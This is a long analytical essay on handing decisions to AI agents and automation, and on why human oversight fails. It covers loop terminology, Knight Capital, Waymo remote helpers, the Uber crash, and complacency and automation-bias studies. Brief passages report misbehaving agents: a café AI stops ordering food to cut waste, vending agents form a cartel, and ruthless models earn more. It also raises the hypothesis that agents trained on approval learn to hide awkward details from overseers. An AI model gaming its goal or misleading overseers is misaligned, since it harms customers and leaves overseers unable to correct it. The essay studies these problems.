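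Faster computers do not solve that problem, although Lange suggested in the 1960s that they had made the market's trial and error obsolete. Machine learning is a stronger reason to revisit the debate, because it can extract patterns that nobody has written down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can record and process knowledge that used to stay in workers' heads, and that this weakens the case for leaving decisions to them. Economists in Hayek's tradition reply that the models learn from choices people made in markets, so replacing the markets with a planner would shrink the supply of such data.

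Both arguments seem right, at different scales. A supermarket chain can move ordering from its shops to a central computer because suppliers, rivals and customers outside the firm still generate prices. Having one computer allocate everything would be a much bigger step. But Hayek's argument gives human decision-makers little protection, because automation does not need a central planner. Thousands of AI agents in separate firms could respond to prices and use local knowledge, as people do now. At present these agents often lack that knowledge. Mona, for example, did not know that the café had no stove, which any barista there knew.

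### Choosing what to optimise

One more sentence in Mona's instructions would have prevented the order for eggs, but a later decision was harder to prevent. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether in the summer because unsold pastries were going to waste. This eliminated the waste but left a wrapped chocolate ball as the only thing to eat, and lunchtime customers walked out.

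If a café's ordering software aims only to minimise waste, the optimal order is nothing. Software can calculate how to reach a goal, but not whether the goal is the right one. The owner can add lost sales to the goal, and perhaps the pleasure of having somewhere nice to eat, but must then decide how much weight to give each. More data can help predict how many customers will leave, but the owner still has to decide how much waste to accept to keep them.

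An agent that maximises its balance may form a cartel, as the vending models did, even though profit looks like a simpler goal because it puts everything in dollars. etailment reports that Petersson, Andon Labs' other co-founder, praised Luna's kindness to its staff but pointed to tests in which more ruthless models earned more. In a large enough system, the choice between such goals affects thousands of people who had no part in making it. Gondauri and Batiashvili call it "human sovereignty" when people stay responsible for goals, limits, exceptions and the final override, even if they carry out few of the tasks.

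### When firms without people take over

Agents might spread through existing firms one task at a time, or new firms without human workers might drive the old ones out. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses a theoretical model to work out the conditions for each. The model separates competence, which raises output per worker in a firm of any size, from coordination, which determines how well that output holds up as the firm grows. In the paper's main example, the best size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 workers, where c measures coordination. That is 6 workers at c = 0.75 and between 16 and 17 at c = 0.9. Above c = 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, and a single giant firm can supply most of a large market.

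A machine can outperform every individual worker and still do worse than a team of them. In one example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. The formula for overall value penalises weakness at either task, so each is worth only 1.8 alone. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each task and is worth 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would outperform either worker alone, but it would do worse than the team if cost and coordination were equal.

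The effect of improving the AI depends on how well people and machines combine. If a mixture of the two produces more per dollar than an all-human or all-machine firm, firms will use both. As the AI improves, the best mixture shifts towards machines, so jobs disappear gradually inside firms. In one of the paper's examples, the number of human specialists in a firm falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero as the AI's skills rise from 3 to about 3.3.

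If firms that mix people and machines do worse than firms that use only one or the other, all-human firms compete with all-machine firms. This can happen when the more productive kind of worker is also the better coordinator, because replacing some of those workers lowers both productivity and coordination. Suppose an all-human firm makes 10 units per dollar at the lowest wage people will accept. People keep their jobs if an all-machine firm makes 9.9 units per dollar, but the human firms close if the machines improve by only 2%, to 10.1. In another of the paper's examples, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when AI coordination reaches about 0.85.

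Present evidence fits gradual change better than sudden displacement. Imas and colleagues cite benchmarks on which groups of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, and estimates that imply doubling the number of agents raises output by only 39% to 60%, though these estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner. New firms built around AI still employ people, though about 25% fewer than comparable start-ups. Sudden displacement has looked most plausible on freelance websites, where people work alone and coordination matters least.

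The model describes scenarios without forecasting them. It assumes that firms can copy an AI without limit at a constant price, and the paper lists regulation, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts among the things that could stop a single giant firm from emerging. Legal responsibility is another obstacle. News Anyway notes that Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff, so even this supposedly AI-run shop has a company with human owners behind it. But the model explains why a slow decline in human work so far would be poor evidence that the decline will stay slow.

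For allocation, premise 1 is probably already true if one counts decisions. A chain with 500 shops that each stock 20,000 products makes ten million ordering decisions in every round, and people can look at very few of them. The premise holds less well if decisions are weighted by their consequences, because people still decide how much a power line may carry, which districts lose power first, how much food a shop may waste and, in the end, whether Luna's employee keeps his job. Generative models can now attempt many of these decisions, but the experiments give little reason to trust them to do so alone. A firm could still hand over such decisions by changing a few permissions in its software, without the better robots that wiring a car would require. Some insurers and public agencies already use software to decide claims.

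## Humans in the loop, on the loop and out of it

A firm that lets software make decisions must choose whether each decision waits for a person. Engineers describe the options as a human in the loop, on the loop or out of it. They use these phrases so loosely that two firms with a "human in the loop" may have quite different arrangements.

### Where the terms come from

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, studied how people control underwater robots. An operator on a ship gets a delayed, poor image of the seabed, so steering every movement by hand works badly. It is easier to give the robot's computer a goal, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. This is called supervisory control. Sheridan and Verplank ranked the ways of dividing the work between operator and computer on a ten-level scale, and Sheridan published a revised version with Raja Parasuraman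 and Christopher Wickens in 2000.

At level 1 of the later scale, the computer gives no help. By level 4 it suggests a single option. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether the person is told afterwards. At level 10 it acts without involving people at all.

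The 2000 paper also applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software that forecasts demand on its own but leaves a buyer to write and send the order therefore rates high on analysis but low on choosing and carrying out the action.

These terms spread through the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch used them to distinguish three kinds of weapon. With a human in the loop, a weapon fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it chooses targets and fires, but a person can override it. With humans out of the loop, it chooses targets and fires without any human involvement. A gun that defends a ship against missiles may have to fire before anyone could approve the shot, so its operator can at best override it.

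### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the image of a person in or on a loop obscures the important question of what the process would do without that person. They define a human as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that human's contribution, and they call this a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces its decision by default but the human can prevent, change or override it, which they call a switch.

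Suppose an agent proposes an order for 300 compressors at noon, while the supervisor is at lunch until one. If the supervisor is in the loop and must approve the order (level 5), it is still waiting at one. If the supervisor is on the loop and has 30 minutes to veto it (level 6), it goes to the supplier at half past twelve. The supervisor's absence delays the order at level 5, but at level 6 the firm also pays for any mistake in it. Baum and Laux therefore consider the step between the two levels a change of kind, although the scale counts it as one more increment.

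A supervisor who approves every order and one who vetoes none let the same orders through while both are at their desks. When they are asleep, away or overloaded, orders that need approval wait, and orders that need only the absence of a veto go through. The heat-pump maker has no supervisor on shift for two thirds of the day.

The label also depends on which decision is meant. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks a new route by default. Its driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes, so it is incomplete to say that the car "has a human in the loop".

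### During, after and before

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop control by its timing. In the real-time form, which they call synchronous, a person watches the system and can step in before a decision takes effect, which may be hours later. For example, if purchase orders go out in a batch at midnight, someone who reads them at eleven is exercising real-time control.

In the after-the-fact form, a person reads logs every day or week and changes how the system will decide in future. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who, for three months, each reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. Such review scales well because nobody has to be present when a student asks a question. But it cannot help a student who has already received a wrong answer, and it helps later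 students only if someone acts on it. The university used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered.

In advance oversight, a person sets limits before the system acts and revises them after seeing how it behaves. Automatic emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but someone who can adjust its sensitivity still has some control over it. The weakness is that the person has to anticipate the danger when setting the limits.

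If setting limits in advance counts as being on the loop, few systems leave humans entirely out of it. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, uses "out of the loop" for an agent that acts alone with occasional guidance. Baum and Laux could classify some of that guidance as advance control. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about how a system works and still disagree about whether it has a human on the loop.

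### One supervisor at the heat-pump maker

At first, the heat-pump maker's supervisors had a switch for every decision. Suppose the firm now requires a supervisor to sign any order above $50,000, and the 300 compressors cost $60,000.

One supervisor can oversee different automated systems in different ways. On Monday morning, the compressor order cannot go out until she signs it, and the schedule will move the larger pump to Thursday unless she objects. Every Friday, she reads a list of who received pumps and adjusts the delivery rules for the following week. She controls the brazing robots through a force limit she set last month, because she could never react quickly enough to stop a moving arm herself.

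If she also reviews the purchasing log on Friday, she will be assessing purchases she signed off herself. Baum and Laux warn that a person who both runs a process and oversees it may lack critical distance, and they suggest that someone elsewhere in the organisation review the overall pattern. In a firm with four supervisors, that might mean exchanging logs with a colleague, which is easy to arrange but doesn't make the reviewer very independent.

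### What a gate costs

A gate suits decisions that are hard to reverse because it stops the process until a person approves, so nothing happens if that person is busy, confused or absent.

Requiring human approval reduces throughput. If a proper check takes six minutes, the four supervisors can make 320 in an eight-hour shift, or 1.6% of the day's 20,000 decisions. Checking all of them would take 2,000 hours a day, or 250 supervisors. If the four supervisors had to approve everything, they would again have 5.8 seconds for each decision. Decisions made at night would also wait until morning, so a robot that needed approval to retry a joint might stand idle for 16 hours.

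Firms can require human approval for only a few decisions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examines a public collection of workflows for coding agents and finds human approval in 36% of them, mostly for steps that destroy data, change live systems, spend money or affect outsiders. The paper recommends putting the check on the irreversible step, partly because earlier research found that people trust plausible-looking plans too readily.

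That advice is sensible, but the error may be hard to notice at the irreversible step. The compressor order, for example, is correct for the inflated forecast. A signature would do more good earlier, for instance on any forecast that moved by more than 20%. An hour spent tracing the jump would take the time of ten ordinary checks, but it would correct the order, the schedule and the deliveries together. It is difficult to know beforehand which of the 20,000 decisions so many others depend on.

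### Moving from in to on

Many engineers regard having a human in the loop as temporary. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including banking, defence, cars and telecoms. Nearly all agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop as their confidence grew. A consultant on underwater robots for the energy industry wanted people in the loop at the start, but said firms could then "incrementally release the human".

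Not everyone could make that move freely. An engineer at a bank described a policy requiring a human in the loop for every AI system. An architect of defence surveillance systems said that national law did not allow a human to be merely on the loop for lethal decisions, but that the law would change rapidly in an active conflict.

The interviews were mainly about AI in software engineering, and the researchers chose interviewees for variety, so the interviews can't show what share of firms plan to remove their gates. But they are decent evidence that experienced people see removing gates as a normal part of adopting AI. Some interviewees already had a practical reason to want this, because the work of validating AI output was growing faster than people's capacity to do it.

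Whether growing confidence justifies removing a gate depends on the source of that confidence. If a year passes without a bad order, the agent may have made no mistakes, or supervisors may have corrected them. If no orders were rejected either, it may be because nobody checked them. The heat-pump maker would learn more by carefully checking randomly chosen decisions. If it found no errors in 3,000 checks, which would take the four supervisors nearly ten days, it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about one in 1,000. That would still allow up to 20 wrong decisions a day, and the estimate would apply only while conditions stayed similar.

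### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A switch can cover far more decisions than a gate because the person acts only on exceptions. It works only if someone finds the exception and acts before the harm is done. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, failed to do this on 1 August 2012. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

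Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a trading function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter this function used to determine when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new code reused the signal that activated this old function.

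When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders with no working counter to stop it. Knight made four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up with billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had chances to intervene. Starting at 8:01, its systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the disabled function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account mixed trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen lagged behind the trading, raised no alarms and did not display the account's $2 million limit. The technology team then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code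 from the seven servers where that code was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

In Baum and Laux's terms, Knight had people on the loop throughout, since they could have disconnected the system. But they had no clear guidance on when to do so, and they looked for the cause while the orders continued. If the loss built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. That choice was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight, because the software normally handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and disconnecting it would also have interrupted legitimate business.

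Knight was unusually badly prepared, so its failure doesn't show that switches generally fail. It had automatic shutdowns for some other trading strategies, and the SEC concluded that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the failure. That technician would have had to review only one software change, whereas no firm could have had people carefully review each of four million trades before it went through.

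### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, gives people a narrower role. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) says that remote assistance staff do not continuously watch the cars. When the driving software cannot resolve a situation, it sends them a question and can use or reject their answer. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

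By September the fleet had grown to more than 3,800 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, which repeated the earlier staffing figure. If the number of staff on duty had not changed, each person would cover about 54 vehicles, but no newer staff count seems to be public.

These remote helpers fit neither of Baum and Laux's categories neatly. While a car waits for an answer, the helper works much like a gate. Between questions no helper is watching, so the software has to detect when it needs help. It may do that well when a lorry blocks the lane, but it will not send a question about something it has confidently misread.

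The staffing ratio gives only an upper limit on how much help the cars need. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. Seventy people have 4,200 working minutes between them in an hour, so they can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on an average ride. They may spend far less. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is based on letters to seven companies and reports that all of them refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

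A low average also doesn't show what happens when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that officials at a later city hearing heard that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires.

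If 700 cars sent a question at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people would need five minutes to answer them all, and some cars might wait in the middle of a junction. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should govern how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

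Waymo's remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. It described the confirmations as a precaution from its early deployment that it was now adapting to its larger scale. The engineers anticipated this move, and it may be right, because a confirmation that never changes what the car does only adds delay. Outsiders cannot tell whether that was true of these confirmations without knowing how often the staff corrected a car.

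Human answers can also make things worse. According to Markey's office, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had assured the senator that its software can reject bad suggestions, but it did not reject this one.

### Whether a routine gate is oversight at all

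Faas and colleagues go furthest in arguing against gates, writing that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". Baum and Laux similarly hold that someone who clicks "approve" on everything without judging it is in the loop but is not an overseer. This seems correct if oversight means seeing a decision, judging it and being able to stop it. A supervisor who signs the compressor order after five seconds has the power to stop it but hasn't judged it.

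But a routine gate can still protect people. At Knight, one employee approving an order every second without reading any would have let through 2,700 in 45 minutes instead of millions. A timer could have imposed the same limit for less money, so this benefit comes from the delay, not from human judgement. Some routine approvals also involve a little judgement. A bored supervisor who misses an order for 300 compressors may well stop one for 30,000. Most real gates therefore provide some oversight, although it may be too little to justify the cost.

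Baum and Laux also claim that a well-run switch may protect better than a perfunctory gate. Whether it does depends on how supervisors choose which decisions to check. Suppose 20 of the heat-pump maker's 20,000 daily decisions are wrong, and ignore for simplicity that the system makes most of its decisions at night. If supervisors approve everything in seconds and catch one error in 50, they stop an average of 0.4 wrong decisions a day. Suppose they instead use a switch and spend their time on 320 careful checks a day, which catch 80% of the errors they examine. If an alert system puts half of the wrong decisions among those 320, they stop eight a day. If they pick the 320 at random, they stop about 0.26 a day, which is worse than the routine gate.

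## Why people who watch reliable machines miss their failures

The heat-pump maker's supervisors could catch 80% of the errors they examine only if they stayed alert and knew the work well. Both are harder when a machine does the work and rarely fails. Engineers met this problem decades ago in the control rooms of chemical plants and power stations, and the best-known description of it is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983).

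### What the designer leaves to the operator

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to remove them. But the operator still has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which often means taking over when something goes wrong.

Manual skill fades without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth. An expert who used to control a chemical reactor's temperature by hand may do it like a novice after a few years of watching a computer do it. He will also take over only when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual, and he may be unable to tell whether the temperature is swinging because of the fault or because of his own overcorrections.

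An operator who takes over in an emergency also lacks recent knowledge of the plant and has no time to acquire it. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

Watching the computer is nearly as hard as taking over from it. The firm installed it because it decides better or faster than the operator, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If a cooling valve is slowly clogging, the controller opens it wider, and the temperature looks normal until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training operators.

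Her paper argues from earlier studies and treats as one several problems that researchers have since separated. A supervisor could miss the 300 surplus compressors because she never opens the purchasing screen, where the orders are nearly always right. She could open it and approve the order even though the sales figures beside it show no jump in demand. She could search the day's orders for mistakes but stop too soon because she so rarely finds one. Or she could notice that something is wrong but know too little about the week's schedule to work out what.

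### Complacency

Complacency means checking a usually reliable system less than its failures warrant. Never opening the screen would be an example. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the software missed. For some participants, the software caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

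After about 20 minutes, the people whose software had constant reliability were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. But when participants only had to watch the systems, they caught malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the software was. The problem therefore came from how people divided their attention between tasks.

This result does not fit well with Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. She based it on older experiments in which people looked for faint, occasional signals. The simulated aircraft probably went wrong often enough to keep people interested, whereas a well-run plant would not. Still, the result suggests that a firm makes its supervisors more likely to miss failures by giving them other work during quiet hours.

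### Following a wrong instruction

Automation bias means following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she and two colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and reporting when they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

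Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six more. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six.

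On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, so overestimating it does not explain their errors. Students who said that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but a correlation among 39 people does not establish the cause.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it got about 89 of the 100 events right, while those without it got about 84. Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed.

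### Errors that hardly ever appear

Some misses have nothing to do with trust in a machine. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

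*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* gives the usual explanation that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. Habit may also contribute, because someone who has pressed "nothing there" a hundred times may press it again before finishing the search. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, so radiologists there routinely search for something they rarely find.

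Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly. This also produced more false alarms, which in a hospital would mean more healthy patients called back for tests.

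Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors and still let fewer through. If 1,000 pictures contain 500 tools, missing 7% of them lets 35 through. If the pictures contain ten tools, missing 30% lets three through. A firm that makes its software more reliable may therefore end up with worse reviewers but fewer uncaught errors. It is worse off only if the remaining errors are much more serious, or if it takes bigger risks because it believes somebody is checking.

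If one in 1,000 of the heat-pump maker's decisions is wrong, a supervisor who checks 80 random decisions a day will see an error about once every 12 working days. The 30% figure comes from searching pictures and may not apply to reading purchase orders. But expecting someone to catch 80% of errors seems optimistic when they have found none for two weeks.

### Losing track of the situation

A person can also notice a failure and be unable to deal with it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, software that recommends decisions from stored rules. Their control ranged over five levels, from deciding everything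 themselves to watching the software decide. Then the expert system failed, and they had to carry on without it.

After the failure, people who had been watching took longer to decide and understood the situation less well. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but were worse at saying what the facts meant. These effects were smaller for people who had kept some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working things out to passively receiving information. If so, a more detailed screen would not help the heat-pump maker's supervisors much, because it would give them more facts but no more practice in putting them together.

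### What training and expertise do not cure

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review of this research by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. The review also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, cites error rates of around 55% among professional pilots in flight simulators, in situations where they could have checked the information they needed.

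The verdict on training may be slightly too strong. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs, and working in pairs did not reduce errors. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. But students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce, presumably because remembering to question an instruction is easier than remembering to check when the aid gives none.

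Expertise also helps, but it doesn't prevent these errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

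### Five seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, because Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians away from crossings. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed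 it to wait one second before taking emergency action, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the operator heard a warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

The software had been driving for 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that the operator's phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. In between, the car travelled roughly 100 metres. According to the investigators, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. They called the long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

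In the crash, the operator was clearly not watching the road. She may also have lost situation awareness, since in the last second she had to make sense of the road before she could steer. The crash is not evidence of automation bias in the narrow sense, because the software gave her no wrong instruction, and nothing suggests that she had lost her driving skills. People also look at phones in ordinary cars, so a single crash cannot show how much the automation contributed.

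The NTSB also blamed Uber's management. The company had removed a second operator from its test cars some months earlier, and it could review video of its operators but rarely did. Skitka's result casts doubt on whether a second operator would have been enough. But her co-pilots were doing multiplication problems while they monitored, and someone whose only task was watching the road might have done better.

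### Losing the skill

The four mechanisms can affect someone within an afternoon. Skill loss takes longer, and it is harder to measure because researchers need to know how well people worked before the automation arrived.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Bainbridge had worried about both manual and mental skills, and at least in these pilots the mental ones were more fragile. A supervisor of purchasing software needs those mental skills too.

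The most widely cited study of current AI, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, is about colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

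The fall of six percentage points is large, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so other changes at the same time could have contributed. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. In the examinations that used the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than the unaided rate beforehand. Such systems usually raise detection, so the patients or the workload may have changed, or the doctors may have become so much worse that the AI did not make up the difference.

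Even if the AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to waiting for the AI's marks and so looked less carefully on days without it, a habit that might disappear within weeks. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work with the AI and others without it for several months, then test all of them unaided. The Polish results are a good reason to run that study, but they do not establish that AI makes doctors forget how to find adenomas.

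Evidence about people who never had the skill is harder to gather. Bainbridge noted that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. If firms also cut the junior jobs where people learn the work, the problem will become visible only when the current experts retire.

### Do agents degrade their overseers?

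Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the ironies of automation to AI agents. They argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities needed to oversee it. Users must pursue their own goal while approving the agent's steps, following its plan and foreseeing side effects, and the agent generates material faster than anyone can read it. Users begin to approve steps without paying close attention. They also do less of the underlying work, so they become less able to recognise a bad step.

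Some of the evidence for this comes from measurements, including the colonoscopy study. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brains of people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used a language model. That is weak evidence of lost ability, because someone who uses a calculator presumably also does less mental arithmetic at that moment and can still do it afterwards. Neither the doctors nor the essay writers were overseeing an agent, so these studies concern the effects of using AI and provide little evidence about overseeing it.

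Research on developers who supervise coding agents is closer to the claim. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts would let errors through, but they do not show that the developers had become worse at their jobs. People who say they feel cut off from the code they review, or find the work mind-numbing, describe something closer to degradation, but these are self-reports, with no test of what they missed.

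People can misjudge the effect of AI on their own work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been faster. The trial measured speed rather than oversight, and it used tools that are now old. But if people can be wrong about whether a tool sped them up or slowed them down, they may also overstate or understate how much their attention fades.

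Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential loop between tired overseers and the way agents are trained. Developers often train models on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce confident summaries and leave out awkward details, which would make the next overseer's job even harder. Mitchell and colleagues cite findings that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, which supports one step of the loop. To support the whole loop, a study would need to show that newer versions of an agent win more approvals from tired reviewers without making fewer mistakes.

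Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a longer plan. This is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder. Their other reply, that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up, is less certain, because an improvement that made agents easier to supervise would help people adapt.

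### When checking less is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers were too quick to blame the person watching. Nobody can look at everything at once, so a sensible supervisor looks less often at whatever seldom goes wrong. She will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. To show that she is complacent, a researcher has to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often than that.

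Suppose each check takes $5 of a supervisor's time, and a purchasing program develops a fault once every 1,000 hours on average. The fault costs the firm $10 an hour until somebody finds it. If she checks every T hours, the checks cost 5/T dollars an hour. A fault runs for T/2 hours on average before the next check, so faults cost 0.001 × 10 × T/2 dollars an hour. The total is lowest when T is the square root of 2 × 5/(0.001 × 10), which is about 32 hours. On this schedule a fault runs for about 16 hours on average, and checking more often would cost the firm more than it saved.

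The objection is serious for experiments that only count misses. It is weaker against the result of Parasuraman and colleagues, because their constant condition included software that was always poor. Sensible participants would have watched that software closely, yet people in the constant condition as a whole did substantially worse than those whose software varied. The objection is weaker still as a defence of Skitka's students when they followed wrong instructions, because the correct reading was in front of them, although they also had a joystick to attend to.

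Even if we accept the arithmetic, a supervisor has to know what a failure costs to choose the right interval between checks. If the fault cost $1,000 an hour instead of $10, the best interval would be about three hours. A supervisor who still checked every 32 hours would cost the firm about $16 an hour in checks and faults, instead of about $3. The program with the $1,000 fault fails as often as the one with the $10 fault, so she could not learn from daily experience which one to check more often, and she may never have seen a failure.

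Some evidence suggests that people respond more to frequency than to stakes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes experiments in which some targets were common and others earned a higher reward. When the two conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect on people's searches. But higher rewards for the rare targets did help people find them, so stakes can guide attention if someone makes them clear.

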